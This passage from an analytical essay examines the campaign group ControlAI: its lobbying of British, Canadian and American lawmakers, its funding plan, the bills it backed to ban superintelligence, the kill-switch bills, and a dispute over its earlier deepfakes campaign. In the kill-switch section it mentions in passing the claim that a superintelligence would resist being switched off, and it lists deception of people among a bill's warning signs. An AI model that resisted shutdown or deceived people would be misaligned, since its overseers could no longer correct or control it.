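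Supporters have also raised the subject in Parliament, where the House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence and extinction risk in January 2026. ControlAI says it prompted both. In the second, on 29 January, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath raised the idea of an international moratorium. According to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), one speaker who had co-chaired the parliamentary group on AI for nine years said he was optimistic about AI's potential but "increasingly alarmed" about its direction.

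Ministers are harder to reach. ControlAI has briefed the Prime Minister's office, but lgonza and the co-author found only about one documented ministerial meeting for the group between late 2024 and the end of 2025, compared with at least 530 for the AI industry and its supporters. This gap is more serious than the shortage of MPs because ministers negotiate treaties.

### Canada and the United States

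In Canada, one employee with no previous policy experience briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year. Leahy and Alfour testified about extinction risk to the House of Commons ethics committee in December 2025, Miotti testified there in March 2026, and Leahy spoke to a Senate committee in April. By August, more than 30 Canadian lawmakers supported the campaign. The statement they signed asks for a prohibition, so each signature is more valuable to ControlAI than a British one.

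In the United States, ControlAI had met 18 members of Congress and briefed more than 90 congressional offices by April 2026, with little more than one full-time employee. ControlAI says this took five months, while lgonza and the co-author say it took about nine. These were meetings, not endorsements, and Congress has 535 voting members.

### The $50 million plan

In April 2026, Miotti and colleagues asked donors for about $50 million a year, which they thought would give ControlAI roughly a 10% chance of achieving an international ban. They put the chance at about 30% with $500 million a year. In a footnote, they said they reached these probabilities "mostly by gut feeling".

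The smaller budget would pay for about 18 people to brief members of Congress. It would also fund operations like the British one throughout the G7 and in EU institutions. About $16 million would go to advertising, which would buy nearly 1.8 billion views at a typical YouTube price of $9 per thousand.

The same footnote lists six things that have to go right. ControlAI must keep a good internal culture while growing very fast, its cost estimates must hold, and it must be able to keep raising money. Superintelligence must become one of the ten most prominent issues in the United States and two or three other major countries. Their governments must then understand the danger well enough to choose effective measures. Finally, the major powers must join a ban, or the countries that want one must be strong enough to deter the others. For the overall chance to be 10%, each step would need on average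 a 68% chance of succeeding if the previous ones had, which seems generous for the last three.

Their advertising figures are another reason for doubt. Miotti and colleagues argue that awareness has to spread throughout society, and that a person must see each message at least seven to ten times to remember it. They cautiously estimate that $50 million a year would reach every American adult only about three times. More realistically, they would concentrate on 5% or 10% of adults, which might worry some members of Congress but is far from the whole of society. The larger budget fits their theory better, though readers objected that the post gave no real calculation for either probability.

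The argument also assumes that nearly everyone who understands the danger will want to avoid it. Miotti and colleagues expect rival countries to find that they share this interest, because nobody benefits from a machine that kills everyone. But a government may believe that superintelligence would bring power without believing that it could kill everyone. In September 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

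### Two bills to ban superintelligence

ControlAI drafted the British bill, and its *UK ASI Draft Bill* says that Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, helped. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the bill on 8 September 2026. ControlAI's draft bill on deepfakes was apparently never introduced.

The bill would make developing superintelligence a crime punishable by large fines or prison, and would restrict the technologies that lead to it. It would also require the government to seek a global ban. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, the definition depends on whether a system can seriously damage national security by displacing, evading or disabling the human authorities. This avoids having to measure intelligence, but a court would have to judge what a system could do before it had done it. The bill will almost certainly fail, because private members'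 bills seldom pass without government support. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) explains that legislators often use them to raise awareness.

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. He and Representative Greg Casar presented the bill on 23 September. It would ban AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or could destroy humanity, and systems with warning signs such as the ability to deceive people, modify themselves or help design weapons of mass destruction.

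The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit their plans before development and get approval before public release. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Sanders's office adds that the department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, and that companies that broke the law would face a "corporate death penalty".

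There is no evidence that ControlAI helped write this bill. Miotti announced it in a post as the first American bill of its kind, and ControlAI has said it is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans. The bill resembles *A Narrow Path* in restricting dangerous capabilities and requiring approval in advance, but other groups have also made such proposals.

ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* supports banning superintelligence in one country alone, but calls a domestic ban on data centres "unilateral disarmament", because the technologies that lead to superintelligence also have other uses. The same objection applies to a national pause on all advanced AI, so such a pause conflicts in one respect with ControlAI's own position. But the distinction between banning superintelligence and banning the technologies that lead to it is hard to maintain, since ControlAI's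 British bill would restrict some of those technologies domestically.

The American bill has little chance of becoming law under an administration that favours rapid AI development. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously, wanted a "more measured approach".

### Kill switches and stopgap measures

ControlAI has also supported laws about more immediate dangers. In March 2026, Sobel proposed the first, an amendment to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, with the support of 11 other MPs. The amendment would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency, such as a large disruption to critical infrastructure. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says the group worked with Sobel on the proposal, which would also define superintelligence in law. In a later PoliticsHome article,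 Sobel urged the House of Lords to take up the amendment in the autumn.

The American AI Kill Switch Act followed in July, days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had been involved in what it called an "unprecedented" cyber incident. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, sponsored it. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported that it would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading companies to slow or shut down dangerous models. Companies would also have to report incidents and build the technical means to shut a model down.

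ControlAI campaigned for this bill, but there is no sign that the group drafted it. Leahy endorsed it in a statement released by the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, and added that more work was needed on the risk of extinction. ControlAI also supplied the text for 5 Calls' *Support the AI Kill Switch Act*, a page that helps Americans call their representatives.

Miotti has since published a post called *Stopgap Measures to Address Immediate AI Security Threats*. The title sounds like a change of course for ControlAI, which says it works only on extinction risk, and the kill-switch bills do address a different problem. They could help against a model that attacks a power grid next year, but they would not stop anyone from building a superintelligence. Under ControlAI's own theory, they would not stop a superintelligence after it was built either, because it would resist attempts to switch it off.

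The idea of a kill switch is older than the single focus, however. In 2023, Miotti wanted governments to be able to halt training runs, and an early ControlAI post, *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, argued for such a power because of extinction risk. Under *A Narrow Path*, the developer or cloud company would have carried out the shutdown, at least at first. One reader objected that a company might hesitate because of the cost, and suggested giving the switch to the regulator. Both kill-switch proposals of 2026 give the decision to the government.

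Some supporters have shifted their arguments further from extinction than ControlAI has in its own texts. In July 2026 Fortune (2026) described Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords, as leading ControlAI's British campaign. She told the magazine that Britain was falling behind in AI development and relied completely on American and Chinese models. Sobel told the Commons that a "truly sovereign" Britain could not allow superintelligence, although he also explained why nobody could control it. Arguments about sovereignty may win over politicians who find extinction far-fetched, but Berger's complaint could just as easily lead a government to build more powerful AI of its own.

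The kill-switch laws depart less from ControlAI's single focus than another campaign like Ban Deepfakes would. They apply to the most powerful models and their developers, and they would give governments a power that ControlAI has wanted since its first month. But lawmakers would be acting on hacking and damage to infrastructure, which a politician can take seriously without believing that AI might kill everyone.

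## 2026: was the deepfakes campaign a means to another end?

Twenty months after the deepfakes campaign ended, people on LessWrong began to argue about why ControlAI had run it. They were responding to *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (Alfour, 2026), which accused others in the field who fear extinction from AI of always finding something more respectable to do than tell politicians about it. Alfour wrote that some do technical research, while others campaign on AI but leave out extinction because that is easier. He thought the 112 British lawmakers who had signed ControlAI's statement on superintelligence proved that plain speaking works. Two readers replied by bringing up ControlAI's own deepfakes campaign.

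### Habryka's accusation

The first, a commenter named David, was glad that ControlAI had dropped the subject, because campaigns on current issues often turn into dishonest scaremongering. Alfour denied that ControlAI had misled anyone about deepfakes. Habryka disagreed, because he thought the campaign page exaggerated the danger, used "extremely cherry-picked statistics" and contained no real arguments. He also guessed that Alfour had acted in bad faith, working on deepfakes mostly to slow AI down and not because he thought they were very harmful. He offered to persuade Alfour, if that guess was wrong, that heavily regulating AI because of deepfakes would obviously not be worth it, extinction risk aside.

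Alfour answered that the page was for the general public, and he restated its points for the forum. He said deepfakes make scams and identity theft easier, and let people make pornography of others without their consent, which most people find abhorrent. The tools are so simple, and need so little material, that private individuals are at risk as well as celebrities. He said the full argument was in the policy report. He asked Habryka to say which passages overstated the problem and invited him to make the cost-benefit case, but Habryka did neither in that thread.

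Habryka was right about the statistics, since ControlAI had chosen the most alarming growth figures available, but he was wrong that there were no arguments, because Miotti and Wasil's report has plenty. His guess about bad faith depends on his view that the regulation would so plainly do more harm than good that a well-informed person must have had another reason to propose it. The proposal did have a large downside, because in practice it would have stopped companies from releasing capable image models for download. But it is hard to weigh that against what happened to the girls in New Jersey, and 86% of British adults wanted a ban. Someone could consider all this and sincerely agree with ControlAI.

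### Two explanations from ControlAI

Alfour himself had given better evidence than Habryka's guess. In the same post, he wrote that ControlAI started with short campaigns "to get things going funding-wise", and that these dealt with extinction "but also many other things". It then raised the money for a long campaign on superintelligence alone. He gave this as an example of the evasion he was criticising, which he said ControlAI knew "from the inside".

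Two months later, he, Miotti and Amadori gave a different explanation in a footnote to their $50 million plan. They called the deepfakes campaign "a sincere effort" and said they believe deepfakes need legislation. They said they had moved to a single issue after refining their thinking, and did not mention money.

Both accounts can be true, because a group can choose, from the problems it thinks are real, the one that will help it raise funds. They are harder to reconcile on why the campaign ended. According to Alfour, the founders needed money before they could concentrate on superintelligence, while according to the footnote, they came to see that they should concentrate on it. ControlAI's first months favour Alfour's version, because Miotti was already asking for a worldwide cap on training runs in October 2023, so he already knew what he wanted. The group did learn a method in 2024.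 Alfour says it began the superintelligence campaign with traditional advocacy, could not tell whether this was working, and only then turned to the Direct Institutional Plan.

He does not explain how the early campaigns brought in money. Donors may have been willing to fund only short projects, or the first results may have persuaded them to fund a longer one. In either case, one of the campaign's purposes was to build an organisation that would work on something else. Miotti and Wasil also hoped that rules on deepfakes would prepare lawmakers for later threats. The organisers therefore probably ran the campaign mainly for the sake of another goal. There is no evidence for Habryka's stronger claim that they did not really think deepfakes were very harmful.

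### The founders' own standard

In 2023 Leahy and Alfour said that people who fear extinction in private but advocate something milder in public are lying. Alfour repeated this standard in the 2026 thread, writing that anyone who believes in extinction risk and works at an AI policy organisation is being dishonest unless they make that belief "abundantly clear". He applied this even to single documents. In his view, if the staff of Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, care mainly about extinction, it is bad that their report on AI trends leaves it out.

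The deepfakes report and the statement that legislators signed both fail that test.

The dispute came up again in another thread, in May 2026 or soon after, this time over a charge that ControlAI's leaders had been "quite consistently deceptive" and had strategically conflated extinction risk with other issues to win political battles. Amadori attributes this charge to Habryka. Miotti replied with a list of occasions when the leaders had spoken publicly about extinction, including Leahy's address to the House of Lords in September 2023 and his debate at the Cambridge Union that October. The next entry is from October 2024, which leaves a gap covering the whole deepfakes campaign. That month, Leahy, Alfour and Miotti published *The Compendium*, a long explanation of the risk, and Miotti published *A Narrow Path*.

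Miotti offered the list only as examples, and he could have added at least one from those months. While the campaign was running, Leahy gave TIME an interview headlined "To Stop AI Killing Us All, First Regulate Deepfakes". ControlAI made the same connection on its undated poll page. So the leaders were open about extinction in general, but left it out of the texts they gave legislators. That omission was a real lapse by their own standard, but much less serious than consistent deception.

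Amadori complains that Habryka makes a sweeping accusation and, when challenged, retreats to two small incidents, the deepfakes campaign and an old quarrel about moderation. In *Epistemic range of motion and LessWrong moderation*, Habryka and Alfour recount that Alfour privately asked for the removal of comments under a post by Jacob Hilton, who then worked at OpenAI. One comment compared the company to the cigarette maker Philip Morris. Alfour considered the comments insults, while Habryka considered them fair criticism and kept them. The quarrel does not support the accusation, because neither of them treated it as a question of whether people should talk about extinction. The deepfakes campaign is harder to dismiss as a small incident, because it was by far the longest of ControlAI's three early campaigns.

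In that conversation Alfour also said that if you invite people to your place, you should not do things that would have kept them away had they known in advance. This principle fits the deepfakes campaign better than it fits a web forum. Some legislators might not have supported a ban on deepfakes if ControlAI had told them that its founders expected AI to kill everyone. Others would have signed anyway, because they wanted the ban for its own sake and the statement committed them to nothing else.

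### The case for starting with present harms

Alfour recalls that before 2025, many experts warned ControlAI that politicians could not listen to talk of superintelligence and extinction. Some advised it to work on "current issues" instead. The idea is that addressing present harms can lead to regulation of advanced AI.

One reason to think so is that campaigning on present harms brings allies. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* criticises a technical community for sounding the alarm about existential risk before it had built a coalition with broad appeal. *We are fighting a shared battle* argues for alliance on principle, because AI harms, whether or not they threaten human existence, come from AI companies' power to make decisions for everybody else without oversight. On this view, an actor whose voice has been cloned and a researcher who fears extinction have the same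 complaint against the same firms, and neither is using the other. ControlAI's supply-chain liability fits this argument well, since it would have made developers accountable to outsiders for what they build.

The public also responds more to harms that are close at hand. In *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a technology founder new to AI safety relies on a trial by Social Change Lab, which studies protest and social movements. The Lab randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI, then measured how willing they were to act. In the results, reported in March 2026, environmental damage scored 100, the highest on the Lab's index. Job losses scored 58, harm to relationships scored 38, and human extinction scored lowest, at 14. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, so the trial measured some behaviour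 as well as opinion.

The founder sees the same pattern outside the trial. The largest protest ever held by PauseAI, which campaigns against extinction risk, drew about 300 people. In one small Pennsylvania town, more than 1,800 people signed a petition against a data centre and stopped it.

Lawmakers can also expand a law against a present harm. The founder cites Molly Russell, a British teenager who died after Instagram's algorithm had shown her harmful content. Her father's campaign shifted the debate from harmful content to how companies design their platforms, and the Online Safety Act followed. Ministers have since added new offences to the Act and moved to cover AI chatbots. Political scientists call such cases "focusing events" because one visible harm draws attention to a wider failure of regulation.

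This is good evidence that a law can spread to new products and new kinds of abuse, but weaker evidence that it can lead to a ban on superintelligence. Every extension so far has protected people from harmful content or services, and none has limited how capable a model may be. Parents who want a chatbot kept away from children have no particular reason to object if its developer trains a larger model.

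### The case against

ControlAI now rejects using issues like deepfakes to lead people toward concern about extinction. Miotti and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that a ban on superintelligence would mean giving up economic and military advantages, so governments will look for half-measures. They argued that even after a campaign gets attention, only people who understand that their survival is at stake will hold out for a real ban. In their view, a public that merely dislikes AI will accept something weaker, and vague dislike is "sometimes actively harmful".

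They cite the environmental movement as a warning. They argue that it recruited anyone who felt warmly about the environment, including anti-capitalist groups, and so ended up opposing nuclear power, carbon capture and market-based policies that would have reduced emissions. Miotti fears that a general movement against technology would go wrong in a similar way, and says this is partly why ControlAI keeps its message narrow.

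The comparison leaves out a success of the environmental movement, which helped win the treaty that phased out the chemicals destroying the ozone layer. But that treaty dealt with a short list of substances and one clear danger, which supports ControlAI's preference for a narrow demand.

More than 800 local groups in 49 US states oppose new data centres, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, and in 2025 such opposition stalled over $156 billion of planned construction. No campaign about extinction has come close to that. Yet the protesters object to water use, noise and electricity bills, and a developer could satisfy many of them by building somewhere else. The founder answers that people who get involved over one harm can learn about others. That is a reasonable hope, but the Social Change Lab trial did not test it.

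*AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative* had earlier raised a similar objection, arguing that slowing AI down is not the goal and that regulation without an explicit focus on existential risk can do more harm than good. Its author has since changed their mind about part of this. A milder version of the worry may apply to the deepfakes proposal, which did not restrict scaling. Legislators who adopted it might have felt that they had dealt with AI.

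Campaigning on a second cause can also make people trust a group less. *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* imagines an astronomer who announces that an asteroid has a 50% chance of hitting Earth, and between television appearances posts constantly about zoning reform. She may be right about zoning, but people will wonder how seriously she takes the asteroid. Suspicion can also fall on the earlier campaign. A politician who backed a ban on deepfakes, and a year later hears from the same group that everyone may die, could reasonably ask why the group first approached them about deepfakes.

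The Future of Life Institute is a counterexample to the claim that a second cause must ruin the first. It called for a pause on the largest AI training runs in March 2023, helped lead the campaign against deepfakes in 2024, and published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence in October 2025. Miotti and colleagues call that last statement "great". But the Institute was older and much better known than ControlAI, and its call for a pause was already famous when it took up deepfakes. A legislator who met ControlAI through the deepfakes campaign had much less evidence of its wider concerns about AI.

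### Did the supporters follow?

If the deepfakes campaign was a way to recruit politicians for the campaign on superintelligence, some of those who signed the deepfakes statement should have gone on to sign the superintelligence one, as John McDonnell did. But the deepfakes statement has 63 names and the superintelligence statement had 125 by May 2026, so at least 62 supporters of the second had not signed the deepfakes one.

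The true overlap must be smaller. The July 2024 general election replaced about half the House of Commons. Miriam Cates lost her seat, and Jess Phillips became a minister, which makes it awkward to sign a campaign group's statement. Many supporters of the deepfakes campaign had no chance to go further, so a small overlap would not prove that they were unwilling.

ControlAI's early results are more informative. In April 2025, *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance* relayed Alfour's account that the group began by cold-emailing MPs and peers. It obtained 60 meetings and 20 signatures, a rate of one in three, whereas about half of those it briefed later signed. A group with dozens of friendly legislators might have expected to do best at the start, when it could approach them first. The lower early rate is only weak evidence that the old contacts did not help much, because ControlAI's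 staff were also less practised then.

Miotti has said that in the UK "we started from 0". He was explaining that other countries had been easier because ControlAI could tell politicians there that dozens of British lawmakers already recognised the risk of extinction. ControlAI already had British supporters for its deepfakes campaign, so he probably meant that nobody in Britain had yet signed up to the extinction risk. If so, he was right, and his remark is evidence against the idea that the deepfakes campaign was an on-ramp to the extinction campaign, because its 63 signatures had not led to any on extinction.

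There is some evidence that the two subjects appeal to the same people. David picked five MPs at random from the superintelligence list and looked up what they had said about AI. One, Ben Lake, had made a speech on superintelligence. For the other four he found nothing, or remarks about deepfakes, Grok's fake nude images and the effect of data centres on the climate. The sample is tiny, but it fits a picture in which politicians who already worry about AI will sign a statement on extinction when asked, then return to the harms their constituents write to them about. In that case, an earlier campaign on deepfakes would have made little difference.

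### The opposite criticism

Other critics think attention is being diverted the other way, from present harms to imaginary ones. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) compares AI companies with the tobacco executives who met in New York in December 1953 to plan their response to research on smoking. The cigarette makers asked for more evidence so that governments would wait. Kayser-Bril argues that the AI industry protects itself from regulation by flooding the debate with future risks.

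This criticism is aimed at companies, and it fits ControlAI poorly because ControlAI wants laws that would stop those companies' most ambitious work. But ControlAI's briefings do quote the heads of AI companies on the danger of extinction, and if such warnings draw attention away from other concerns, they do so largely regardless of who repeats them.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings about AI catastrophe distract the public from AI's immediate harms. In three survey experiments, 10,800 people in Britain and the United States read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained the greater concern. This is strong evidence that such warnings don't distract the public, at least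 in the short term. It is weaker evidence about legislators, who have limited time and have to choose which bills to work on, though the British Parliament found time for both subjects in early 2026.
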